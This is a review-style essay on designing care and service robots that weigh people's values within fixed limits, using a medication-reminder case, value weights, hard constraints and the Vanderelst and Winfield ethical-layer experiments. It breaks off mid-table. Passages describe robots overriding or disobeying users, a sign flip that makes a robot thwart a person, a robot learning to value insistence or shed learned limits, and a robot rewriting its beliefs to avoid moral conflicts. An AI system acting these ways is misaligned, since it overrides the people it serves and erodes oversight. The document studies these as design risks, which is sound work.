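# Robots that adapt to people's values within fixed limits

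## What does it mean for a robot to adapt to people's values within limits?

Robots in homes, hospitals and streets have to suit the people there, who often want different things. A robot adapts to people's values when it changes its choices according to what the people around it consider important, such as privacy or independence. It adapts within limits when some of its behavior stays the same regardless of what anyone wants. Work on such robots draws on control engineering, psychology and machine ethics (the attempt to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act), and these fields use some of the same words in different senses.

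A case from elder care shows most of the difficulties. A robot in an assisted-living home reminds residents when their medicine is due. A resident can acknowledge or snooze a reminder, and the robot can detect with good accuracy whether she takes her tablets. One evening she snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken them. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), which takes the dilemma from Anderson and colleagues, gives the robot three options. It can report the missed dose to a care worker, which protects her health but takes the decision away from her. It can log the event and do nothing more, which respects her choice but may leave her worse off. Or it can remind her again, which encourages her to take the medicine but still lets her refuse.

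### Values, beliefs, norms and weights

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges actions and outcomes. In the medicine case, wellbeing conflicts with autonomy, which stakeholders in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) understand as a resident's ability to make her own decisions and act on them. Such conflicts are common. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives the example of a robot that interferes with a person's autonomy by putting social connectedness first.

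A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks only the options or outcomes at hand. The resident may prefer to skip tonight's tablets and still care a great deal about her health. Some researchers merge the two. Abbo and Belpaeme, in *Values in Social Robots*, define values as "a preference over states of the world", in deliberate contrast to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Their definition suits software because a program can rank states. But it also makes one skipped dose count as evidence about her values, when it may show only what she preferred that evening.

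A belief is what a person or a robot takes to be true of the world, including what an action will cause. In a robot, a belief is stored data. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Control* describes controllers in which each layer uses a belief state, which carries remembered features from one moment to the next. To choose sensibly, the medicine robot needs at least a belief about whether the resident has swallowed the tablets and another about how much harm missing a dose of this drug does. It could be wrong about both. For example, it may believe she hasn't taken the tablets when she took them in the bathroom.

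A norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a kind of situation. Abbo and Belpaeme give the example of a host who tells an arriving friend, "You can remove your shoes if you want." The friend has to work out how optional this really is, and may feel uncomfortable either way. Norms often serve values, though people can keep a norm long after forgetting which value it served. A care home may have a norm that staff hear about every missed dose, but there may be no such norm when the same woman takes the same tablets in a private flat.

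A value weight is a number that sets how much one value counts relative to others when they conflict. Suppose the robot rates each option from 0 to 1 for autonomy and for wellbeing, gives autonomy a weight *w* and wellbeing the remaining 1 − *w*, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. The following totals use invented ratings.

| Option | Autonomy | Wellbeing | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.8 |
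|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.74** | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Log | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.55 | **0.76** |
| Remind again | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |

So the same robot reports, reminds or logs depending on one number. A change in its beliefs can affect the result just as much. If the robot learns that the resident cannot safely miss the drug, the wellbeing rating for logging might fall to 0 and for another reminder to 0.3. With equal weights, both options then total 0.45, so the robot chooses reporting, which totals 0.50, although nobody's values have changed. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, sets out the standard formula from decision theory, in which an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (how much it prefers that outcome) by the probability it assigns to it, and adds up the products. Two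 agents can therefore choose differently because they want different things or because they expect different things, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which.

"Value" also has two technical senses in robotics, which describe what drives the robot and need not involve what matters to the resident. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from then on. A medicine robot that earned a point for every swallowed tablet would assign a high value to the state "resident is holding a glass of water", whatever she thought of the tablets. Developmental robotics, which builds machines that acquire skills through experience somewhat as children do, uses "value systems". Yang describes these as starting from innate values and modifying them as the robot interacts with its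 surroundings, with value measuring how much effort an agent will spend to gain a reward or avoid a punishment.

### Where values can enter a robot's controller

A robot's behavioural architecture is the arrangement of software parts that turns what it perceives into what it does. It usually has layers, and *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) explains how this design came about. Early robots built a model of the world, made a plan and then executed it, but the world could change while they were planning. A rival school dropped plans and stored maps and let sensor readings drive the motors almost directly. Such a robot could run into a wall if the sonar echo bounced off at an angle, because it had no record of the wall.

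Around 1990, at least three groups arrived at much the same compromise, which divides software into three layers by the kind of memory it keeps. The controller, at the bottom, runs fast feedback loops between sensors and motors and keeps almost no memory. The sequencer, above it, uses a record of what has happened to select which behaviour the controller should run, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway. The deliberator, at the top, makes predictions and plans, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator produces an answer.

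Motor control, action selection and planning are still recognisable as separate jobs. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans a building. A planner chooses the floor and the room, and lower-level skills let the robot navigate, scan, pick things up and put them down. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer robots in which a large pretrained model plans the actions and revises them as feedback comes in. This model may be a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Steering such a model means getting it to act on a stated value, for instance with a prompt, when its default choice would be different.

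Values take a different form in each layer. In motor control they can only be numbers, such as how near the robot comes, how fast it moves and how loudly it speaks. For a resident who prizes her privacy, it might stop at the door and point its camera at the floor. The medicine case, as described so far, belongs one layer up, in action selection. At this level designers can add an ethical layer, a module that checks or ranks the robot's candidate actions on ethical grounds before the robot carries one out. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, describe one that runs about once a second. It generates a few possible actions, predicts where each would leave the robot and the person, scores those predictions, and overrides the existing controller if the best and worst scores differ enough.

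A planner can sometimes prevent the dilemma. It could move the reminder to after supper because the resident likes to eat first, or have her decide in advance what should happen if she misses a dose. Abbo and Belpaeme also put their value reasoning at the planning level. In their proposed design, language models in the top tier adjust the behaviour of the two lower tiers, which handle the sensors, the motors and the execution of tasks.

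The lower layers of a robot's control system tend to enforce physical limits, because the higher layers can be too slow. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a planner that needs two seconds may be useless for avoiding a collision. It describes local controllers that accept a goal from a higher layer only if it falls inside an operating envelope that engineers have verified. Otherwise, the controller modifies or rejects the command and reports why. A safety filter is a component that changes or blocks a command at run time if the command would break a limit of the strictest kind. But a filter that monitors only forces and distances can't detect an invasion of privacy, because the robot may move into a bedroom in the same way whether or not the resident wants it there. A layer that has information about what the resident wants has to enforce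 that limit.

### Free values and free actions

A designer can leave both a robot's values and its behaviour open to change. Value flexibility is how far the robot's values or their weights may change from person to person or over time. Behavioural fluidity is how widely its actions may vary while its values stay the same.

The medicine robot's values can change while its actions hardly vary. The weight it gives to autonomy could be anywhere from 0 to 1, differ between neighbours, and shift as a resident recovers from an operation, but the robot would still only report, log or remind. The cleaning robot, by contrast, always aims to clean as many rooms a day as it can, but it may take the floors in any order, put off a room full of people, and combine its skills in sequences that no programmer wrote. A simpler kind of adaptation happens in the motors. Under adaptive control, an arm that picks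 up an unfamiliar load retunes its control settings to keep following the same path.

The risks differ too. If a robot has only three actions, an engineer can check whether each would be tolerable under the worst possible weights. If they all are, she can be fairly comfortable letting the residents set the weights. When behaviour is fluid, she cannot list every action in advance. A cleaning robot with a single harmless aim might sweep someone's papers off a desk to finish the room sooner, and inspecting its values beforehand would have revealed nothing wrong. A robot that runs on a language model can have both freedoms, since a new prompt can change the value it acts on and the model can compose actions that its designers never listed.

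### Default rules and hard limits

A default rule is one that the robot follows unless stated conditions for an exception hold. For example, the medicine robot might have to report a missed dose unless the drug is safe to take late and the resident has asked to manage it herself. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* describes a robot with rules that it can bend in a similar way. A hard limit is a restriction that no value weight, instruction or learning may override. A good candidate for care work comes from the *Agency* page of the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass: "The robot does not physically constrain or force the user." Under that limit, the robot may not hold the resident's wrist until she swallows, even if her health would benefit and her daughter has asked for it.

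A hard limit removes an option before any scoring starts. A very large penalty doesn't work as a substitute, because its effect shrinks as the weight on that value falls. If forced medication were added to the table above, with a wellbeing rating of 1 and an autonomy rating of −5, it would total −2 at equal weights, which seems low enough to rule it out. But if the weight on autonomy fell to 0.01, it would total 0.94, ahead of reporting at 0.89.

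Control engineers make the same distinction. In model predictive control, which *Physical AI* describes in detail, the controller repeatedly searches for the commands with the lowest cost over the next few moments, while keeping the robot's states and commands within permitted sets. A person's values could shape the cost, but hard constraints fix the permitted sets, and the controller may not leave them to lower the cost. Engineers may also soften chosen constraints with slack variables, which let the controller violate a constraint but add a penalty to the cost when it does. This is sensible where requirements conflict, but a softened limit becomes another weighted term that the controller can trade off against the rest of the cost.

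Some restrictions are hard to state in a form that a machine could enforce. The HRI Value Compass raises concerns about coercion and about small, repeated moments that wear down a person's ability to decide, such as when a care robot insists on an action. Insistence, unlike contact force, has no unit of measurement. A second reminder to take tablets is probably kind and a tenth is probably pressure, but no sensor reading shows where kindness becomes pressure. A designer can set a fixed limit of, say, three reminders, but that limit only approximates the restriction people wanted.

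### Why neither extreme is satisfactory

The simplest design would drop the weights and apply one fixed rule everywhere, but it would serve some people badly. "Always report" may suit a ward for people with advanced dementia, but it amounts to surveillance for a retired pharmacist who takes her tablets at her own hours in her own flat. "Always log" would suit her but would put the patients on the ward in danger.

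"Do what the user asks" is also a fixed rule, and it works no better. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) is set in a care home where a resident may want cigarettes although smoking is forbidden, or where someone may send the robot for a wallet or medical records. It proposes that a service robot should consider the consequences of a request and sometimes "intelligently disobey" it, but acknowledges that an outright refusal can humiliate the person who asked.

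One option for hard cases, described in *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), is a robot that queries the caregiver whenever a resident's request falls outside the prescribed care, which keeps the robot in a supporting role. This seems right when a diabetic resident asks for candy. In the medicine case, however, the robot would unintentionally report the resident's skipped dose to the care worker just by asking what to do.

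The opposite extreme from a robot with fixed rules is one that takes all its values from the people around it. Suppose it learns from complaints. The resident complains about reminders but never when they're missing, so the robot learns to stop reminding her. Nobody intended that, and she might object to it herself if asked on a good day.

Vanderelst and Winfield make a more general argument about the scoring step of their ethical layer. For each action, the layer scores how well things turn out for the person and how well they turn out for the robot. The robot helps the person if the layer ranks actions by her score, and competes with her if it ranks them by the robot's score. If a minus sign is put in front of her score, the robot uses the same predictions about her behaviour to make her lose. In their example a programmer makes the change, so the argument doesn't show that a learning robot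 would make it on its own. It does show that a good understanding of what someone wants is no safeguard, since a robot needs the same understanding to thwart her. If learning can change the scoring rule, nothing else in the system protects that rule. A designer can let the resident choose the size of the weight on autonomy and still fix its sign.

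## Can a robot's behaviour be derived from people's values and beliefs?

The medicine robot changed its choice when its value weights changed, and also when its beliefs changed. This suggests that engineers could give a robot the resident's values and a good set of beliefs and let it work out what to do, instead of writing a rule for every situation. This approach rests on the assumptions that people themselves act on values and beliefs, that a computer can represent both, and that a robot with the same representation will act acceptably. None of these assumptions is entirely certain. Psychologists find that people's values often predict their behaviour only loosely. Computer scientists can represent values in some detail but have done less to connect them to beliefs. Even a perfect copy of someone's values would not by itself determine what the robot does.

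### How well people's values predict what they do

Much of the research on this question uses Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Benevolence (care for the people close to you) is next to universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), and both are opposite power and achievement.

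According to the theory, people across cultures share these values but rank them differently. In Schwartz's survey, a person rates items such as "equality" or "pleasure" as guiding principles in her life. The scale runs from −1 (she opposes it) through 0 (it is unimportant) to 7 (it is of supreme importance). A resident who wants to manage her own tablets would probably score high on self-direction. A care worker who wants to hear about missed doses may be acting on benevolence or security.

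In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) ran three studies of how strongly each value relates to the everyday behaviour that expresses it. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. This is a problem for care robots, because people in a care home most often appeal to benevolence and security when they want to protect someone.

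Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure may explain the differences. If a care home expects kindness from everyone, people who don't value kindness much will behave kindly too, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour who values it. Social pressure may also affect whether residents take their tablets. When a nurse stands by the bed with a glass of water, nearly everyone swallows them, including residents who resent it.

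Psychologists express the relation between a value and a behaviour as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and commonly treat 0.1 as weak, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as strong. If both follow bell-shaped curves across the population, then at a correlation of 0.3, someone who scores above average on the value has about a 60% chance of being above average on the behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The chance is 53% at a correlation of 0.1 and only 67% at 0.5. A robot that predicted a resident's behaviour from her values alone would therefore often be wrong.

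The average correlation may hide a difference between people, though. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) estimated the correlation separately at different levels of value importance in a large, varied sample. It was stronger among people who considered a value very important. The pattern held even for behaviour that circumstances constrain, such as the share of spending that goes on clothing and footwear. So a robot might reasonably expect a resident who values independence highly to act on it, but could predict very little from a neighbour's mild interest in it. These results call for some caution because participants reported their own behaviour, and people who think of themselves as independent may find it easier to remember acting independently.

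Values can also predict what people don't do. Growing evidence suggested that people with materialistic values tend to care less about protecting the environment and do less for it. This led Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013) to carry out a meta-analysis, pooling the results of many studies on materialistic values and the environment.

These findings weaken the argument less than they might seem to, because the robot has to choose something the resident would endorse, not predict from her values whether she will take her tablets. People can judge by standards they often fail to meet themselves, and a resident who forgets her tablets can still value her health. The argument therefore doesn't require values to drive most of what people do, as long as people judge the robot's behaviour by their values. The findings are a bigger problem for a robot that tries to infer the resident's values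 from her behaviour.

### How a computer can store a value

A program cannot use a word like "fairness" until someone specifies what counts as fair. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) show how to do this with uHelp, a phone app for asking one's social network for help with everyday jobs, such as finding chairs for a party. A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness in the app as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without ever offering any. A community that supports older people rejected this because it wanted its older members to feel free to ask without giving anything back. It understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

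Osman and d'Inverno store such meanings in a *value taxonomy*, V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" and, below it, "reciprocity". Others are properties, which are conditions that a program can check, such as whether the app has spread tasks evenly among volunteers. E is the set of links from general nodes to more specific ones. A node can have two parents. For example, "equal treatment" may belong under both social justice and equality. Properties can appear only at the bottom of the taxonomy. The third part, I, assigns an importance to some or all of the nodes. In the uHelp example, importance runs from −1 for a value that the group opposes to 1 for a value of the utmost importance.

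A parent's importance must be an average of its children's, so users need to supply only some of the numbers. For example, if fairness has an importance of 0.5 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 0.2. Osman and d'Inverno have written a program that works out missing numbers and stops with an error message if the numbers it receives are inconsistent.

To adapt the taxonomy to a new group, the designers keep the nodes and links and change the importance numbers. The community that supports older people assigns an importance of 0 to the properties about reciprocity and 0.9 to the property about an even workload. If the taxonomy doesn't contain what a group means by fairness, the designers first add a node for it.

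The program can then score behaviour. For each property, it multiplies the importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies the property, and then it averages the results. Suppose that a community gives balanced give and take an importance of 1 and an even workload 0.5, and that its rules and incentives satisfy the two properties to degrees of 0.5 and 0.9. Its alignment with fairness is then

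(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

The score of 0.475 is hard to interpret by itself. A community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance. The calculation also leaves out a third property in the taxonomy, which has an importance of 0 for this community. Including it would lower the score to about 0.32, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. The formula can rank options within one taxonomy, but a designer couldn't use 0.475 as a pass mark for every home.

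A more serious problem can arise when someone turns a label into a property. Osman and d'Inverno explain balanced give and take as not asking for more help than one offers. But their formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and the score rises with the ratio. A member who asked for help ten times and offered it twice would satisfy the formula, while a member who did the reverse would fail. This is surely a slip, and inverting the ratio would correct it. But the program would run without an error message and reward the greedy behaviour that the parents wanted to stop, with the label "fairness" still at the top of the taxonomy. The misplaced minus sign in Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer is the same kind of failure. Users may not catch the mistake, because in this scheme they agree on the labels and engineers write the properties.

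The medicine robot would need a similar taxonomy. "Autonomy" might lead down to "decides about her own treatment", and from there to a property such as "staff hear about a missed dose only if she has agreed to it". Some people can supply the importance numbers, or at least an order. Osman and d'Inverno worked with three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, who agreed that justice came first in their hospital, followed by non-maleficence (not causing harm), autonomy, and beneficence (which includes preventing harm and providing benefits). This order doesn't settle the case of the missed dose. If keeping quiet about it counts as causing harm, the robot should report it, because non-maleficence outranks autonomy. If keeping quiet only fails to prevent harm, the robot should report it only with her agreement, because autonomy outranks beneficence.

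Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that most users would find it too demanding to specify a whole taxonomy. They suggest that AI could learn parts of it from past interactions and that people could approve or correct the result. The uHelp app and the program that fills in missing numbers both exist, but Osman and d'Inverno don't report a robot that uses the model.

### How beliefs enter the picture

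So far, this provides only half of what the argument needs. Osman and d'Inverno leave the relation between values and beliefs to future research. They also assume that the program can obtain the degree to which a behaviour satisfies each property. For a robot choosing what to do next, this degree is a prediction, so it depends on what the robot believes its action will cause.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) simplifies the prediction instead. It treats values as desirable goals and norms as rules, and it scores a norm by how it changes preferences over moves from one state of the world to another. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices in which each action leads from the current state to the next. It assumes that every action has one certain result and that preferences add up, and it describes both assumptions as simplifications. The medicine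 robot can't rely on the first, because a second reminder may or may not get the resident to take her tablets.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises inverse reinforcement learning for leaving out people's beliefs. In this method, the main one AI researchers have used to try to get programs to learn values, a program observes a person's behaviour, infers a reward function that would explain it, and then tries to maximise that function. In the paper's example, a woman called Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. The program may infer that she values being vaccinated. But it doesn't represent her belief that the vaccine will keep her free of flu, so it can't go on to infer that she values being free of flu.

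This would cause trouble as soon as circumstances changed. If Miriam learned that this year's vaccine didn't work, she would lose interest in it, but a robot that had learned only that she values vaccination would keep booking appointments. A single score for each outcome leaves out the connection between means and ends, and so loses the hierarchy in which some things matter only for the sake of others. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy keeps a hierarchy but wouldn't supply this connection. Its links lead from a general idea to a more specific version of it, whereas getting vaccinated is a cause of being free of flu.

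One proposed design does join values to predictions. It adds a *Moral Belief System* to a robot that already has a world model, which is a continually updated description of the robot's surroundings, and a planning and action system, which suggests actions and predicts their results. The Moral Belief System contains statements that label situations and actions as good or bad, perhaps on a scale. Despite the name, these statements are closer to values than to beliefs, because the robot's factual beliefs are in the world model.

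In a simple robot, the Moral Belief System filters the suggested actions. A robot that makes plans first checks whether the goal itself is acceptable. The planner then proposes one or a few ways to reach the goal, and the robot predicts the side effects of each step and drops or amends any plan whose side effects are unacceptable. Suppose the goal is that the resident has taken her tablets. This goal is acceptable, and crushing the tablets into her soup would achieve it. But she would then be taking medicine without knowing it, so the robot would reject the plan if one of its statements labels this side effect as bad.

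The design also lets the robot revise its moral statements, for example after observing what other people's actions lead to, discussing events with people or other robots, or judging that it acted wrongly itself. As a safeguard, the system shouldn't contain any statement whose adoption would have consequences the system labels as bad. But this tests consistency, and a robot whose statements all favoured obedience to the staff might pass easily. If the robot can revise every statement, a hard limit also has to be somewhere else in the robot.

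A riskier feature of the design lets the robot reconsider its world model when that model clashes with its moral statements. People sometimes reach a new understanding this way. But a robot that labels refusing medicine as bad could also remove the clash by recording that the resident forgot the medicine rather than refused it. The design is only a proposal, so nobody knows how often a real robot would do this.

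### Why the same values can lead to different actions

Suppose that engineers solved all of this and gave the robot an accurate representation of the resident's values. In the following example, with invented numbers, autonomy has a weight of 0.6 and wellbeing 0.4. If the robot reports a missed dose, it gains 1 in wellbeing. It also loses 1 in autonomy if the resident skipped the dose on purpose, which the robot believes with probability *p*, and it loses nothing if she forgot. Doing nothing scores 0. The expected score for reporting is then

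0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × *p* = 0.4 − 0.6*p*.

Reporting scores above 0 as long as *p* is below 2/3. If the robot estimates a 50% chance that she skipped the dose on purpose, reporting scores 0.10, so the robot will report it. If it estimates an 80% chance, reporting scores −0.08, so it won't report it. The robot's choice changes with its estimate, even though nobody's values have changed.

The weights determine how much beliefs can affect the choice. If *w* is the weight on autonomy and 1 − *w* the weight on wellbeing, the choice flips at *p* = (1 − *w*)/*w*. At *w* = 0.75, the robot stops reporting once *p* passes 1/3. At any *w* below 0.5, it reports regardless of why she skipped the dose, and as *w* approaches 1, it hardly ever reports. In between, the choice depends on a guess about her reasons, which the robot can't learn from a sensor that counts tablets.

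The result also depends on what people mean by autonomy. The example assumes that a resident who forgot her tablets loses nothing when the robot reports her, but she might well mind. If she loses half as much as someone who refused on purpose, the score for reporting becomes 0.1 − 0.3*p*, and the choice changes at *p* = 1/3.

Two robots could agree on the values and the beliefs and still act differently. At *p* = 0.5, a robot that maximises its expected score reports the missed dose. A robot that avoids the worst possible outcome doesn't, because reporting could score −0.2, while doing nothing always scores 0. Caution may itself be a value, but the designer can't simply add it to the sum next to autonomy and wellbeing, because it determines how the robot should treat the sums for different possible outcomes.

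The calculation can also only choose among actions that another part of the robot has suggested, and in this case the best action may not be among them. Suppose the robot can ask the resident why she skipped the dose, she answers truthfully, and asking doesn't lower the score. The robot would then report only if she forgot, for an expected score of 0.4 × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.20, twice the score for reporting straight away. But changing the weights can't make the robot ask if its software never suggests asking.

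The robot's behaviour also depends on whose beliefs it uses. If it copies the resident's beliefs along with her values, it will copy her mistakes too. If she thinks her heart medicine is a vitamin, the robot will just log a missed dose. It seems better to combine her values with more accurate beliefs, but then the robot will sometimes do things she would have decided against. Her value weights don't determine whether she will be grateful or furious.

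So the argument doesn't work in its simple form. A robot can use people's values to rank its options, but only after someone has provided the options, the predictions and a rule for decisions under uncertainty. In the medicine case, a designer can supply these by hand because the robot has only a few options.

### Robots that set their own learning goals

No designer can write such a list for an *open-ended learning* robot, which starts without an assigned task. It explores its surroundings and collects skills that may be useful later. It receives a reward when it finds something new, when its prediction turns out wrong or when it gets better at reaching a goal. This approach makes sense in homes because engineers can't foresee what every kitchen will be like.

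A robot can find almost anything new or surprising. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* that it could spend its time on skills that nobody needs. It could also search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. Autonomy here means the robot's freedom to decide what to explore and learn. The robot needs this freedom to cope with places its designers never saw, but it can also use it to do things its users don't want.

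Baldassarre and colleagues propose the *Purpose Framework* to direct a robot's freedom while keeping it. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot represents this purpose internally as a desire. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged, and can also build in ethical constraints. Other desires, called missions, are learned from users. Desires are deliberately general so that the robot can use them to find concrete goals in different places. In one kitchen, the goal may be to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate, and in another, to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case.

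The framework defines alignment by what happens in the world. A person and a robot have different senses, so they will represent sorted fruit differently. But the robot's desire is aligned with the user's purpose if both correspond to the same states of the world in each environment. Baldassarre and colleagues call this *triangular alignment*. It's a demanding standard, because a match in one environment doesn't guarantee a match in the next. A robot that had learned to put round things into separate containers would seem aligned in a kitchen with only apples and oranges, but it would also put away a tennis ball as if it were fruit.

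Users may also want the robot to learn different amounts. One user may only want it to reliably produce any one acceptable arrangement of the fruit. Another may want it to master every acceptable arrangement so that she can choose among them later. Both users have the same purpose, but the second wants much more behavioural fluidity. The framework has a separate formula for each case.

When desires conflict, the robot needs a way to prioritise them. One option is a hard hierarchy, in which the robot must satisfy higher desires before lower ones can influence it. Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of placing safety and ethics at the top, so that a robot told to clean the house would still have to avoid hurting people or damaging objects. A softer option is to multiply the utility of each desire by a priority that can change with the situation. For instance, the robot might give safety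 more weight when children or animals are around.

They illustrate the softer option with an imaginary robot that needs to be near smiling people and to recharge when its battery is low. It has no mission at first. The user then gives it the purpose of visiting people during the day, with a utility of 1. The robot also visits a sleeping person at night, since nothing discourages this. So the user adds a purpose of not visiting people at night, with a utility of −10 if the robot does so anyway, and another of recharging at night, with a utility of up to 1. If the robot visits someone and fully recharges that night, its missions have a total utility of −9.

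The scenario shows how purposes change the scores, but it doesn't show a robot that learns to stay out of the bedroom. Baldassarre and colleagues repeat the robot's earlier behaviour after adding the new purposes so that readers can compare the scores. Giving the missions a low priority would also shrink the −10, as it would any weighted penalty, so a user who means "never" needs the hard hierarchy. She probably also needs a designer to build the rule in as a need, because a mission's reliability depends on how well the robot has learned her purpose.

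The Purpose Framework therefore fixes the needs, lets the missions vary with the users, and leaves the robot free to find its own goals and skills. It is a theory so far, and Baldassarre and colleagues list several unsolved problems. The robot has to learn missions that match people's purposes, recognise in a new place what would fulfil them, and decide which desire to attend to. Even if the robot stores a purpose in the user's own words, it can still fail to match what she meant, because words are ambiguous and the robot may connect them to different things in the room than she does.

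### Values that develop through a body and a history

All these designs start with what people want and try to transfer it to a robot. Some roboticists think values can't simply be transferred. Christian Balkenius, Lola Cañamero and colleagues, for example, argue that a robot's values must develop through its own body and history.

The battery example in the Purpose Framework illustrates how this could begin. In Baldassarre and colleagues' scenario, touching the charger is worth 0.7 to the robot when its battery is at 30%, and nothing when the battery is full. Designers wrote this rule, but the charger's value at any moment depends on the state of the robot's body. A developmental robot would start from innate values like this one and build on them. For instance, it might learn that people help it when it moves gently and push it away when it doesn't, and it could come to seek gentleness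 for its own sake.

There is a good case for this view. The uHelp formula shows how easily a written definition can fail to match the value it should express, and a robot that had experienced the results of its actions might notice the mismatch. People seem to acquire values through experience too. Osman and d'Inverno draw on the psychologist Meg Rohan, who holds that living among people with different priorities may change someone's beliefs about the world, which then change her own priorities. If Rohan is right, engineers can't treat values and beliefs as separate inputs to collect once and combine. A resident who watches a neighbour recover after taking tablets regularly may come to care more about her own health, and a robot that updated only its beliefs about the tablets would miss this change.

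A robot's body gives it little reason to care about the right things, because it needs electricity and working wheels but never has to take medicine. What it learns about people also depends on which people it has lived with. If the staff always praise it when a resident gives in to it, it may learn to value insistence. Engineers couldn't discover this by inspecting a list of its values, because no such list would exist. Further experience could also remove a limit that the robot had learned.

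Experience therefore seems more suitable for teaching a robot to read a situation than for setting the standards by which it acts. After a year with the same resident, the medicine robot might recognise the sigh that means she has decided not to take her tablets tonight, which would give it a much better estimate of *p*. People would still need to tell it how much her decision should count, and that it may not hold her wrist.

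## How have robots been built to choose actions by values?

A few research groups have built robots in which the options, the predictions and the rule for comparing them are separate pieces of software, so that a person can trace how a value led to an action. The groups tested these physical robots in very small environments. In the best-documented case, the environment was a patch of laboratory floor with two small tables. The designers published their formulas, so readers can check how the reasoning works and where it goes wrong.

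### An ethical layer that simulates actions first

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) adds an ethical layer to an ordinary three-layer controller. The layer has four modules and can check a goal, a task or a single movement before the robot carries it out.

The *generation module* adds options to those the controller proposes, because the controller may never propose the one that matters. For example, a robot in a factory hall should always consider stopping a person who is walking towards dangerous equipment, whatever the robot's own job is. The module can also add an option when a predicted outcome is bad, such as warning someone behind a door if opening it would hit her.

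The *prediction module* predicts the outcome of each option. It can store actions with their usual outcomes, which is fast but may fail in a situation the robot hasn't met. Alternatively, it can run a simulation, which requires models of the robot's controller, the person and the surroundings. For a goal such as delivering a package to room 221, the module translates the goal into movements and simulates them.

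The *evaluation module*, which contains the robot's values, converts each predicted outcome into a number or a yes or no, then makes the controller carry out an option or stops it from doing so. The *interpretation module* would explain the choice, for example by telling a woman that the robot kept her out of room 221 because it considered the room dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield left this fourth module out of their experiments, although their software recorded its own internal states for inspection.

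Earlier designs for ethical robots mostly used logic to test whether a planned action satisfied written constraints. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in a later version of their paper for *Cognitive Systems Research*, draw on a theory that people think by mentally rehearsing actions and their effects. They propose simulation as an addition to logic. It suits a robot that judges actions by their consequences, but other values are harder to fit in. If a resident finds a tenth reminder disrespectful, the robot can account for this only if its model of her includes something like humiliation. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the model of the person may be the hardest part to build.

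### Four experiments with two NAO robots

The experimenters tested the ethical layer with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A red robot played the human and a blue robot had the ethical layer. Two tables, A and B, were the destinations, and the experimenters could label either one as dangerous in the software. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, so the blue one didn't have to locate anything with its own sensors.

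Vanderelst and Winfield used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as the values. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. They claim no special status for the laws, which gave them a known order of priority to test.

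About once a second, the blue robot guessed from the direction of the red robot's gaze which table it was heading for. It then considered up to five places to go, namely both tables and three points along the red robot's expected path. It assumed that the red robot would walk in a straight line and would stop if the two came within half a metre of each other. For each option, it scored the safety of both robots from their predicted final distance *d*, in metres, to the dangerous table:

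safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

A robot at the table scores 0.08, a robot half a metre away scores 0.92, and one on the far side of the arena scores almost exactly 1. In the 2016 version, the layer adds the robot's score to the human's if the human has given no order and the human's score is above 0.75. Otherwise it counts only the human's score. It overrides the controller if the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2.

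The table gives approximate totals under these formulas, assuming that an interception keeps both robots at least half a metre from the danger.

| Experiment | Red robot (the "human") | Dangerous table | Totals | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stands still | B | Go to A: 2.00. Go to B: 1.08 | Dropped its original goal, B, and went to A |
| 2 | Stands still and orders the blue robot to B | B | Go to A: 1.00. Go to B: 1.00 | Went to B |
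| 3 | Walks to A | A | Intercept: at least 1.85. Go to B: 0.08 | Intercepted, then went to B |
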